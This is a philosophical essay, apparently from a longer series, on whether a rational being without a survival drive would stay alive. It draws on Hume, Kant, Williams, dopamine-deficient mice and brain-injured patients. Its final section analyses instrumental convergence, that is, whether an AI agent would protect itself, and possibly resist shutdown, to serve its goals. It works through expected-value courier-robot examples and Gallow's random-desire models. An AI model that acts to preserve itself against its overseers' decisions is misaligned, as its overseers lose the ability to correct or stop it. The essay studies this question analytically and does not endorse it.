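On this account, a chess program desires checkmate. It is disposed to make whatever moves it calculates will bring checkmate about, and if its opponent blocks one route, it tries another. It has the kind of goal that Hume argued reasoning must serve, but it has no emotions. Hume might have hesitated to agree, since he thought even the calm passions produce a little emotion. But if Smith is right, a robot like TARS could run from a giant wave without visceral alarm. It would need a standing disposition to do whatever it calculated would get it out of the way.

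A disposition to act may not be enough for wanting. Holton recalls the example of a man who switches on every radio he finds, but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. He has the disposition, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says "I want a pin", takes the pin, announces that his wish is gratified, and puts it down. Similarly, we could imagine a creature that ate and fled from danger without pleasure or satisfaction. We might still doubt that it wanted to live, even if it survived as well as any other creature.

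Galen Strawson holds that desires need not involve dispositions to act at all, a view Milligan discusses in *Whimsical Desires*. Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground, who care a great deal about the weather but have no disposition to do anything about it. A Weather Watcher could long to live and do nothing to stay alive. One might reply that it would act if it could, but Milligan notes that if this counts as a disposition, every desire will automatically involve one.

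Stretching the word "desire" causes a similar problem. Holton points out that if anything that gets us to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition, and the Humean theory becomes trivial. Philip Pettit replied to Smith within the year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's arguments missed the central issue and did not settle the dispute. A rationalist can grant that a desire accompanies every action and still ask where the desire came from. Neil Sinhababu therefore defends a stronger theory, which adds that reasoning can produce a new desire only if it starts from an existing one. Kant and Thomas Nagel would deny this added claim, in different ways.

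### The man who would rather be dead

Immanuel Kant's view of the ordinary case in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) was closer to Hume's than one might expect. He argued that if a creature's preservation and happiness were the whole purpose of its design, reason would serve that purpose poorly, because instinct would guide the creature more precisely and safely. He also accepted that everyone has a direct inclination to stay alive, and for that reason he gave people no moral credit for taking care of themselves.

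In the passage that Hicks (2017) quotes, Kant then describes a man who has lost his taste for life through misfortune and hopeless sorrow. The man is strong-minded, and more indignant at his fate than dejected. He wishes for death, yet preserves his life "without loving it", from duty rather than from inclination or fear. Kant says that only this kind of self-preservation has moral worth.

Kant gives fuller reasons for such a duty in his later *Metaphysics of Morals*. According to *A Duty to Live*, he held that a person's humanity and autonomy work through their body, so nobody can dispose of the body without also disposing of the life. *A Duty to Live* also argues that Kant did not treat all self-killing as morally equivalent and that some of it could be permissible. If so, a being that lived only by this duty would not always protect itself.

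Humeans reply that the man must care about doing his duty. May (2013) gives the modern example of Charlie Crist, who as governor of Florida explained a decision in 2010 by saying "I just think it's the right thing to do". Humeans say that such a belief moves a person because of a motive the person already had, such as a standing desire to do what is right. They predict that a second man who believed everything Kant's man believes, but did not care about duty, would not be moved by his belief about his duty.

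Kant's answer was that reason itself produces a feeling of respect for the moral law, so the man cares about duty because of his reasoning. It is hard to see how the example could decide between the two views, since on both of them the man thinks he has a duty and acts on it. Kant himself admitted that experience can never show with certainty that a person acted from duty alone, because hidden self-love may also have motivated them.

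The example is more useful against Omar, who predicted that a being without a wish to live would not last long. Kant's man has lost that wish and goes on living, and whether we call his sense of duty a desire makes no difference to how long he lasts. But he presumably still gets thirsty and pulls his hand out of a fire, so he hasn't lost everything that keeps people alive. And although Kant thinks reason gives him a motive to continue, he would still rather be dead, so reason has not given him a wish to live.

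### Does tomorrow need a desire today?

Smith names Nagel alongside Kant as a philosopher who bases ethics on rationality. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel separated desires that simply come over us from desires that we reach by deliberating. Hunger comes over a man, but he wants to go shopping because he found nothing appetising in the fridge. Nagel agreed that anyone who pursues a goal wants it, at least in a thin sense. But he denied that the desire always explains the pursuit, because sometimes a reason explains both.

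Nagel's main example was prudence. Suppose a woman feels fine on Friday but knows she will be in pain on Sunday, when the pharmacy is shut. She has a reason to buy painkillers on Friday, and Nagel thought this reason did not depend on her having any desire that day about how she would feel on Sunday. If there will be a reason on Sunday for her to have the tablets, there is already a reason on Friday to get them. Someone who could not see this, he thought, would be failing to think of herself as a single person, equally real on both days. *Moral Motivation*, a blog post, challenges desire-based theories with the similar case of a party tonight and an exam tomorrow.

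The Humean reply is that most of us do have a present desire about the future. Hume's calm passions include a general appetite for good, which would be enough to send the woman to the pharmacy. *A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* agrees, and holds that some earlier desire is part of the original source of every motivation, including prudence. Nagel can say that this makes her reason depend on her mood. If the desire happened to be missing on Friday, she would have no reason to prepare for pain that she fully expected. Hume would accept that, because he thought it was not contrary to reason to knowingly prefer a lesser good to a greater one. I suspect most people find this hard to believe about the painkillers, and their reaction is probably Nagel's best evidence. But it is evidence about what she has reason to do. A Humean could agree that she ought to buy the tablets and still insist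 that she won't unless she already has some desire that moves her to do it.

Smith has tried to give reason a larger role. In his later book *The Moral Problem*, as Holton summarises it, judging an action good means judging that one would desire to do it if fully rational, and a rational agent comes to desire what she judges good. If every fully rational agent would desire to live, Ruth's being would want to live after all. But in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith writes that the book was wrong about what makes our final goals, which he calls intrinsic desires, open to reasoned criticism. He now hopes to find the answer in the nature of agency, where Christine Korsgaard also looks for it.

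Even if Nagel is right about prudence, his argument does not easily extend to survival. In his argument, the woman has a reason to act now because she will exist later and will want something then. If she dies on Saturday, there will be no pain on Sunday and nobody to want the tablets. So the argument gives her a reason to look after her future self, but it needs a further premise to give her a reason to make sure she has one.

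### Something to stay alive for

Bernard Williams offered a premise of that sort in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), replying to Lucretius's argument that death cannot be bad for us because the dead want nothing and so cannot be disappointed. Williams distinguished two kinds of desire, as a Pomona College course page explains. **Conditional desires** are for things a person wants provided she is alive, such as a good night's sleep or freedom from pain. **Categorical desires** are for things she wants to be alive for, such as finishing a piece of work or seeing the Grand Canyon. Only categorical desires give her a reason to go on living.

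Suppose a man called Ned has only conditional desires. As long as he is alive, he wants to be warm, fed and free of pain, and he wants nothing else. If he is alive and comfortable tomorrow, he gets everything he wanted. If he dies painlessly in his sleep tonight, his desires lapse, as a bet does when the match is cancelled and the bookmaker returns the stake. Nothing he wanted has failed to happen in either case, so he has no reason to prefer one to the other.

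The comfortable day satisfies three of Ned's desires and death satisfies none, but choosing the day for that reason treats warmth, food and comfort as things worth staying alive to get. If Ned saw them that way, his desires would be categorical. A conditional desire is more like wanting an itch to stop. The test in *Williams on immortality*, another page from the same course, is whether getting rid of the desire would do as well as getting what it is for. With an itch it would, since having the itch fade does as well as scratching it.

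A toothache could also end Ned's indifference. If he expects one tomorrow that no dentist can relieve, staying alive will frustrate one of his desires and dying will frustrate none, so he has a reason to die. In some formal models, reward-maximising agents seek death for a similar reason. Ned would still look quite normal to anyone watching. He would leave a burning room because burns hurt, but he would have no reason to leave a room filling with carbon monoxide, which he could not smell and which might kill him without pain.

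Williams thought that wanting something gives a person a reason to resist whatever would stop her from having it, so a categorical desire can give her a reason to resist death. Some categorical desires can be satisfied even if she dies, though. A woman who buys life insurance wants her children to be secure whether or not she is alive, and the policy can provide for that. But if she also wants to watch them grow up, she has to be alive to do it.

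Williams did not think that reasoning produces categorical desires. He took his title from a play about Elina Makropulos, who has drunk an elixir and has been forty-two years old for three centuries. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she has become bored and cold. Her intelligence shows no sign of decline, and she can still work out how to live for another three hundred years, but she no longer has anything she wants to do with them. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

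### When someone chooses death

Hume would not have thought Elina's choice irrational. He defended such choices in his essay *Of Suicide*, which he had printed in the 1750s and then suppressed out of what he called, in a letter that Merivale quotes, his "abundant Prudence". He argues in the essay that ending one's life need not violate a duty to God, to other people or to oneself. If shortening a life interfered with God's plan, he says, then lengthening one would too, and it would be wrong to dodge a falling stone.

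Hume's "Of Suicide" describes the decision to end one's life as a conflict between motives. Sometimes "the horror of pain prevails over the love of life", and both are innate. Kant later objected that self-love exists to further life, so a law of nature under which self-love destroyed life would contradict itself. On Hume's account there is no contradiction, because people have several natural motives and the others can outweigh the love of life.

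In the essay, Hume goes further than the *Treatise* strictly allows when he says that prudence should lead us to give up life when it becomes a burden. By his own account, reason alone can't give anyone a motive to live or to die. A person can use it only to work out what will probably happen to her, and her passions determine whether she wants to go on living. So "prudence" here must mean reasoning about how to get what she already wants.

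Hume also claims that nobody ever threw away a life worth keeping, because our natural horror of death is too strong for small motives to overcome. This empirical claim is false. Despair can overcome that horror even when it rests on a mistaken view of the future, and many people who survive a suicidal crisis are later glad they did. The *Treatise* deals with such cases better than the essay, because it lists despair among the passions that are unreasonable when founded on a false belief.

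## What happens to animals and people who lose their drives?

The people Hume wrote about in that essay had motives that outweighed their love of life, but Omar's prediction was about a being with no motives at all. To test it, someone would have to remove whatever makes an animal want things, leave it able to move, see and remember, and measure how long it survived. Nobody has done exactly that, but Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington came close, with mice that cannot make dopamine.

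Dopamine is a chemical some neurons use to signal to others, and it plays a part in movement, learning and motivation. To make it, neurons need an enzyme that produces its precursor, L-DOPA. Neurons that make noradrenaline need the same enzyme, so knocking out its gene everywhere would remove both chemicals. In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic*, Zhou and Palmiter (1995) inactivated the gene and then restored it only in the noradrenaline neurons. The mice's dopamine neurons still grew and connected much as usual, but had almost no dopamine to release.

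### Mice that starve beside their food

For the first week the pups suckle and grow normally. Then they slow down and eat less, and at three to four weeks they starve, even with very palatable food in the cage, as Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) point out in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*. An injection of L-DOPA, which the neurons can turn into dopamine without the missing enzyme, takes effect within minutes. The mice run about and eat more than ordinary mice do, finishing a whole day's food over the next eight to ten hours. If they are injected every day, they grow to adulthood.

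The daily injections make the mice unusually good evidence, because the same mouse can feed itself at noon but not the next morning, in the same cage with the same food. Its failure therefore isn't due to a brain that never formed properly. *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice* (Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues, 1999) reports that mice short of dopamine still approached, sniffed and chewed food but ate less than a tenth of what they needed.

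An experiment with insulin shows how dangerous this is. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and ordinary mice given it eat more over the next few hours. Hnasko, Szczypka and colleagues (2004), in *A role for dopamine in feeding responses produced by orexigenic agents*, gave it to dopamine-deficient mice a day after their last L-DOPA. These mice didn't eat more, and their blood sugar fell by 45 per cent, compared with 11 per cent in ordinary mice with food. At ten times the dose, ordinary mice with food ate and survived, while the dopamine-deficient mice died within two hours. Ordinary mice without food also died at that dose, so eating had saved the others.

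When Hnasko and colleagues gave the dopamine-deficient mice a substance that stops cells from using glucose, their bodies released more glucose into the blood, as those of ordinary mice do. So their bodies still responded to the shortage internally, but the mice did not take the actions that homeostasis also requires.

### Wanting food or managing to eat it

A lack of dopamine also impairs movement, as in Parkinson's disease, and a mouse that can't move its jaws properly would starve even if it wanted to eat. The researchers therefore looked for ways to get the mice moving without restoring normal dopamine signals.

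Apomorphine activates dopamine receptors directly. In *Dysregulation of dopamine signaling in the dorsal striatum inhibits feeding*, by Sotak, Hnasko and colleagues (2005), some doses made the mice move but not eat, and no dose produced more than about a fifth of the eating that L-DOPA did. Caffeine works better, and for a while the mice both move and eat. Robinson and colleagues tested mice on caffeine with two levers, one of which delivered food pellets. Unlike mice on L-DOPA, they didn't come to prefer that lever, and they were slower to collect the pellets they earned.

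Dopamine-deficient mice learned where the food was in a maze. But when the mice had to choose between levers, Robinson and colleagues concluded that those on caffeine had not learned which one worked, although they attributed the general failure to pursue food to weak motivation.

The mice still seem to enjoy food. They strongly prefer sugar water to plain water, according to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*, which is why many researchers now distinguish "liking" food from "wanting" it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed that dopamine makes a neutral piece of information, such as the sight of a pellet, attractive to the animal. According to the blog post about TARS, the robot lacked a similar process for information about danger.

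In a later experiment, however, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues concluded that dopamine-deficient mice had not lost their motivation to eat (*Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, 2017). They filmed adult mice at night with a soft gel to eat, because the mice have trouble with hard pellets. Even three days after their last L-DOPA injection, the mice visited the gel about as often as ordinary mice and spent about as long at it. They still ate less, and they lost more than a gram, a lot for a mouse, after missing a single day's injection.

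That conclusion is probably too strong. Each group had only six mice, and any contact between mouth and gel counted as eating, so a mouse that licked the gel idly would have scored the same as one that ate it quickly. But the result is evidence against the idea that the animals ignore their food. Palmiter (2008), in *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors*, argued that mice without dopamine are not motivated to pursue goals. Perhaps they are both weakly motivated and clumsy at eating, and together these are enough to kill them.

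### Getting one kind of hunger back

A virus carrying the missing gene can restore dopamine to one part of the brain at a time. When Palmiter's group restored it to the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, the mice fed themselves for the rest of their lives without injections. Restoring it to the nucleus accumbens, which popular accounts call the brain's reward centre, did not have this effect. Robinson and colleagues found that mice with dopamine restored to the dorsal striatum worked as hard for food as ordinary mice, even as the number of lever presses required kept rising.

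However, Sotak and colleagues found that amphetamine, which releases extra dopamine, made both the treated mice and ordinary mice eat less. They think feeding depends on the brain releasing dopamine in a regulated way.

After eighteen hours without food, the treated mice ate as much as ordinary mice, but they still didn't eat more when Hnasko and colleagues gave them insulin. They had recovered everyday hunger but not the response to a sudden drop in blood sugar. This is what we would expect if, as LeDoux thinks, mammals have several survival circuits and no general instinct to stay alive. It also suggests that hunger itself involves more than one mechanism.

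Omar has good evidence that an animal can have the body for feeding itself, and some of the knowledge, and still die within weeks. But the mice lost far more than a wish to survive. They pursued hardly anything, which makes them more like Hume's creature of pure reason, which would never start an action, than like Ruth's rational being. Ruth's being is indifferent to death but may still want to finish a proof, and it could decide to eat if it noticed that it couldn't work on the proof without food.

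### People who wait to be asked

Some people lose nearly all their initiative after brain damage, usually to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane called this "loss of psychic self-activation", and others call it auto-activation deficit. Patients rarely move or speak without outside prompting, and they lose interest in things they used to care about. They describe their minds as empty. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* reports that many stay quietly in one place all day.

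The patients can still do things when someone asks them to, but afterward they stop again. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that the syndrome often comes with problems in planning and self-control, but that some patients show no loss of intellect. Some also develop compulsive habits, which they carry out without being asked.

*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois's account of the condition, in which the basal ganglia normally amplify the signal that helps to select a thought or an action and pass it on to the front of the brain. When these structures are damaged, the signal is too weak to start either. The patient can still take in the emotional meaning of a situation, but the prospect of a reward no longer leads to the behaviour that would bring it. But other descriptions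 call patients' emotions blunt and short-lived. If those are right, the patients have lost some feeling as well as drive, and it is hard to tell which loss keeps them inactive.

The difference between wanting to do something and having the drive to do it is clearer in people with adynamia, another loss of initiative after brain injury. They can often talk about their plans and goals. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* reports that they often know what they want to do but lack the drive to begin. This is awkward for Smith's view that wanting something is simply being disposed to do what will bring it about. Smith could say that the disposition is still there and the injury blocks it. But then we can't infer people's desires from what they do, and a being might want to live and still sit motionless until it starved.

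Nobody has tested how long someone with auto-activation deficit would survive alone, because the test would endanger the patient. Researchers who followed some patients over long periods found that their initiative recovered little, so these patients evidently can survive for a long time with other people around. One patient, Mr. M, reportedly stopped swimming in the middle of his own pool, but a single anecdote can't show how such patients generally fare. A patient who eats when his wife tells him to is relying on her motives to stay alive, and he may do so for decades.

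His eating is still an action, and he may do it perfectly well, which suggests that a person can carry out a task without having prompted himself to start it. It doesn't show that he could do so without any motives, since he may still want to please his wife, or at least want the soup once it's in front of him.

### A woman without much fear

Losing drive in general is very different from losing one emotion. The patient known as S.M. has Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed both of her amygdalae. People with this kind of damage startle less at threats, have trouble recognising fear in other people's faces, and fail to learn that a signal means something unpleasant is coming. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares them with psychopaths, who also show these deficits.

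People have threatened S.M. with a knife and with a gun, and she reported no fear. The day after the man with the knife stopped her near a park, she walked past it again. More fear would probably have kept her out of some of this trouble, although she also lived in a poor and violent area where cautious people got hurt too. She has still survived into middle age.

This patient shows that someone can live for decades with very little fear of the usual kind. Her survival is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a person with the same damage who died young would probably never have become a famous patient.

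She can still feel fear, however. In a 2013 experiment, S.M. and two other patients with amygdala damage panicked when they breathed in air that was 35 per cent carbon dioxide. Other parts of the brain must therefore be able to produce panic, and *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* lists the hypothalamus and groups of neurons in the brainstem among the candidates. Patients like these may even panic more readily than other people, which *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* takes as a sign that a healthy amygdala helps to hold panic back.

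A knife frightens only someone who recognises what it might do, and S.M.'s damage seems to interfere somewhere between seeing it and being afraid. Carbon dioxide can cause alarm without that recognition, because the body detects the gas directly. She lost her fear of muggers but kept her alarm about air, which a person needs all the time. She presumably still gets hungry and thirsty too. S.M. is not a counterexample to the claim that nothing can last without a survival drive, because she still has most of hers.

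### Children who cannot feel pain

Pain may be harder to do without than fear. People with congenital insensitivity to pain often have a mutation in a gene called *SCN9A*, which disables a channel that pain-sensing neurons need to fire. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: Novel SCN9A Missense and In-Frame Deletion Mutations* describes a British girl with the condition. At six months, while teething, she bit her fingers and showed no distress. Later she scraped her feet raw learning to walk and bit her tongue until it ulcerated. When she was four she broke a bone in her foot, but because she wasn't in pain, doctors took the redness for a skin infection, and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks.

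Her intelligence was normal and nothing suggests she wanted to hurt herself, but she lacked the sensation that would have made her stop. Such injuries mount up, and *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists them among the reasons affected children tend to die younger. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: A Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder*, add that careful medical attention can lengthen their lives.

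By the age of five, the girl had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. This is about the closest medical example of Ruth's idea of replacing a feeling with a reason. But she stopped only after she had injured herself, and she needed other people who understood why fingers matter. She also gets upset when she sees blood, so the adults weren't reasoning with someone who had no feelings about injury.

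Rules like the one against biting fingers also cover only the injuries that someone foresaw. Nobody had given her a rule for a broken bone that she couldn't feel. Pain alerts most people to such an injury, but she would have needed to inspect her feet every evening, as some people with diabetes learn to do, even if she usually found nothing.

### Gambling without a hunch

Antonio Damasio made the best-known argument that reasoning works badly without feeling. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Their intelligence and memory were average, but they made poor decisions in daily life and seemed to neglect the long-term consequences. His explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that the brain stores links between situations and the bodily changes that came with them. When a similar situation arises, the link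 produces something like a gut feeling, which steers the person away from a bad option before she has worked out what is wrong with it. According to the hypothesis, the damage prevents the brain from forming or using these links.

Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with $2,000 and turn over 100 cards, choosing each time from four decks. Nobody tells them how the decks work. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the original payoffs:

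| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | $250 down |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $250 down |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | $250 up |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $250 up |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. The researchers also tracked tiny changes in sweating by measuring how well the skin conducted electricity. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the patients reacted to wins and losses when they happened, but did not develop the reaction that healthy players showed before choosing from a bad deck.

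The result fits Damasio's hypothesis, but other explanations fit it too. In deck B, the first loss comes on the ninth card, so a player wins $100 eight times in a row and then has to give up a deck that has paid well. Someone who found it hard to change a preference would keep losing, whether or not they had gut feelings. When researchers rearranged the decks so that the losses came early, patients with this damage did about as well as healthy people, which suggests that trouble changing a preference was a large part of their difficulty.

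Deck B causes another problem because its losses are rare. A player who simply avoids frequent losses will prefer B and D, even though B loses money overall and D makes money. Healthy players often keep choosing B, so the task doesn't separate them from impaired players as neatly as its designers hoped. *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats the frequency of gains and losses as an issue alongside the decks' expected value.

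The critics' other main complaint is that players know more about the decks than Damasio's side thought. His side held that bodily signals guide people before they can say which decks are good. But when other researchers questioned players more closely, many could already give a reasonable account of the decks by the time they were choosing well, so the sweating may result from knowing that the next card is risky rather than guide the choice.

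The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because Damasio allows that the brain can skip the bodily change and run a kind of simulation of it, which *Unconscious knowledge: A survey* calls the "as-if body loop". If a player chooses well with no change in her sweating, the simulation may have guided her choice.

Even if Damasio is right about the task, his patients still had feelings while they reasoned. They reacted when they won and when they lost, but they lacked a feeling about losses that hadn't happened yet. They were also playing for money in a laboratory, and bad decisions can ruin a person's marriage or finances without shortening her life. So the evidence somewhat supports the view that feelings help people choose well when they don't know the odds, but it is very little help in judging whether a being without feelings would remember to eat.

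### Brains that evolved to run on drives

All these animals and people have brains that evolved with drives. A brain that has always relied on hunger to prompt eating has never needed another prompt, so it is no surprise that it does badly without hunger. These cases don't show how an agent designed to work without drives would do.

There is some evidence that even a rat's brain can compensate for the loss of dopamine if the loss happens early enough. An adult rat that loses nearly all the dopamine in its striatum will starve unless somebody feeds it. Szczypka and colleagues discuss rats that lost their dopamine as newborns, which can be weaned and go on to feed themselves. The genetically altered mice can't do this, which is puzzling because they never had dopamine. Perhaps the operation on the newborn rats leaves a little dopamine behind, and the growing brain adapts to using it.

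As far as we know, these rats still get hungry, or at least something still makes them go to their food when they need it. They are evidence that a mammal may not need the usual amount of dopamine, but they don't show that it can do without motivation.

The mice lacked an effective connection between needing food and going to get it. Any being that has to find its own fuel needs such a connection, but it need not involve dopamine or feel like anything. Bacteria have one. The patient who waits for his wife to mention the soup relies on her to provide it. Some engineers have built machines with something like bodily needs, and an engineer could build a robot in which a calculation that the battery was low started the wheels directly. Unless a part failed, such a robot could not detect that it needed to recharge and stay still.

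## Would an agent protect itself for the sake of its other goals?

An engineer can give a robot a survival drive by making a low battery start its wheels. Another engineer might leave out that link and give a robot only a job and the ability to work out what would help it do the job. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that this second robot would also look after its battery.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later put it in a single remark, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to stay in working order until the coffee arrives. Bostrom's name for a goal like this is a convergent instrumental goal, because it would help agents with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.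 The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The agent has a final goal that it hasn't yet achieved, and it does whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For most final goals, and in most situations, the agent is more likely to succeed if it goes on existing.
3. So most such agents have a reason to keep themselves in existence, whether or not they value their existence for its own sake.
4. An agent acts on this reason unless protecting itself would cost more than it is worth.
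5. So most such agents will usually protect themselves.

In this argument, survival is an instrumental goal: the agent tries to survive because it has worked out that it needs to in order to achieve its other goals. It would stop trying if it concluded otherwise, so this isn't an instinct. Nor is it an emotion, since the agent can reason this way without feeling alarm or dread. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but they aren't drives in the sense that hunger is.

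If the argument is correct, Ruth's rational being would take care to survive at least until it finished its proof, and Omar's prediction that it would not last long might be wrong.

### A courier with a low battery

Suppose a courier robot values delivering a parcel at 100, and its battery is low. If it keeps running, the parcel has a 0.9 chance of arriving. If it stops in the street, the chance is 0.2, because somebody may find the parcel and send it on. Recharging delays the delivery, which the robot counts as a loss of 5 on the same scale.

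Recharging has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 for the robot, while letting itself stop has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it recharges. Staying in operation adds 70 to the expected value, far more than the 5 that recharging subtracts.

Now suppose a second robot is following behind, and would deliver the parcel with a chance of 0.88 if the first one stopped. Recharging still gives the first robot 85, but stopping now gives it 88. Staying in service adds only 2, which is less than the 5 that recharging subtracts, so the robot lets itself run down. Its goal is still to get the parcel delivered, but its own survival now adds little to the chance of that.

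We can write the chance of success if the agent survives as *p*, the chance if it doesn't as *q*, the value of success as *V* and the cost of protecting itself as *c*. Surviving is then worth *pV* − *c* and perishing is worth *qV*. The agent protects itself when the first is larger, which is when

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *c*.

In words, the gain in the chance of success, times the value of success, must exceed the cost.

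| Situation | Chance if it keeps running | Chance if it stops | Value of the gain | Cost | Does it recharge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 | 5 | Yes |
| Nearly equal backup | 0.9 | 0.88 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Same backup, parcel worth 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Parcel already delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | No |

Once the parcel has arrived, the robot has no reason to recharge and may stand in the customer's hallway until its battery is flat. Staying in service can even hinder the delivery. If the robot has broken a wheel and is blocking the lift that its backup needs, it has a reason to let someone scrap it, even if staying in service would require no effort or resources.

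So far, the robot has been certain to stop unless it recharged. If the risk of stopping were only 2 per cent, recharging would gain it 2 per cent of 70, or 1.4. That is less than it would lose by recharging, so it would carry on. It recharges only when the risk is above about 7 per cent. How careful the robot is therefore depends on how much it is needed to achieve its goal, how much the goal matters, and how likely the danger is.

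The courier robot's goal of making the delivery is much like one of Williams's categorical desires, since it doesn't lapse if the robot stops. The backup robot can then make the delivery, just as life insurance can provide for a parent's children if the parent dies.

### Desires drawn at random

The courier is a convenient example because somebody chose its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) asked whether the argument holds for an agent whose goals we know nothing about, an imagined superintelligence called Sia. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If this is right, we can't infer what Sia wants from her intelligence, and Gallow proposes to treat her desires as a random draw from all possible desires.

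He represents desires by giving a number to every "world", meaning a complete way that history could turn out. The higher the number, the better that world satisfies Sia. A random draw has to meet three conditions:

- We don't expect any world to satisfy her better than any other.
- A world's number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as the same distance below it.
- Learning the number for one world tells us nothing about the number for another.

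Gallow then asks whether Sia has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing a particular act from a menu of *n* acts. With four acts, she favours one of them in this sense if her chance of choosing it is above 25 per cent. An act can meet this standard and still be unlikely. He points out that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are not at all likely to pick 500,000,000.

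His Proposition 1 is that, if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational and infinitely many make the second more rational. If an agent assigns one value to some worlds that recharging makes more likely than stopping does, and a lower value to every other world, then recharging is more rational for it. Infinitely many pairs of values fit this description, and the same method produces infinitely many desires that favor stopping. An agent whose only goal is to destroy itself, for example, would obviously favor stopping.

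This result doesn't refute Bostrom, who was talking about what most agents would do. But Gallow also proves that randomly drawn desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts. Every set of desires that favours recharging has an equally likely mirror image that favours stopping, in which each number above the average becomes one equally far below it. So in a single choice between living and dying, with nothing to decide afterwards, the odds are even.

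Gallow does find three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it is usually middling. The value of an act with a certain result isn't averaged in this way, so that act is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. This bias doesn't clearly favour survival. Gallow suggests that if Sia is a highly disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

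Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, but is certain to take the first if she changes her desires now. If she keeps them, she will take whichever prize she now likes better. There are three possible results: she changes her desires and takes the first prize, keeps them and takes the first, or keeps them and takes the second. If the values she places on these results are drawn at random from the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires two times out of three.

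Sia is also biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. For example, she might be offered a different prize each day for many days, where taking one ends the game. Today's prize is worth taking only if she prefers it to every later one, so she will probably wait.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that risking death can keep more choices open than playing safe. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose the game has at most ten rounds. She then has eleven plans, because she can take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or never take it. Ten of the eleven begin with playing a round. If she is equally likely to adopt any of the plans, she will probably play.

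Gallow concludes that random desires do not generally favour self-preservation. Whether Sia protects her life depends on the details of the decision she faces.

### The objection about first steps

A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that none of his models included the kind of act Bostrom had in mind. The reader argued that self-preservation matters because it puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, while Gallow's main result covered only choices with no further choices after them. Gallow answered that he was trying to prove results about every decision, not to model a particular one. If Sia, the agent in his models, chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is still equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

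The reader replied with an agent that has a million steps to change the world. It can make a million small changes, or use the first step to improve its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. For any two complete plans, each may be equally likely to be the better one, but nearly all the best plans may still begin by improving the technology. Similarly, any two raffle tickets have the same chance of winning, but if nine tickets in ten are blue, the winner will probably be blue. Gallow had said he was not at all confident about the million-step case. More plans might begin with the improvement, but those plans might also leave more to chance.

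The reader seems to be right that comparing complete plans doesn't tell us how they are likely to begin. The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes comes from counting how plans begin. Suppose Sia can shut down now, which leads to one world, or carry on and later choose between three others. If the strengths of her desires for the four worlds are all drawn from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the one she wants most, so she carries on three times out of four. The roulette game gives the opposite result because the safe option gives her a life with nothing left to decide, and few real lives are like that. Gallow has shown that random desires don't favour survival in every decision, but his reasoning implies that they do when death would end an agent's choices and survival would not.

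Another reader questioned the condition that the number Sia gives one world is independent of the number she gives any other. Under this condition, she might love a world in which the parcel arrives at noon and hate one in which it arrives a minute later. The courier values all worlds in which the parcel arrives about equally, so it benefits from being able to steer events toward them. Most goals that anyone has described are more like the courier's, which may be why Bostrom's premise seems much more plausible than Gallow's results suggest.

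### What a living agent can still do

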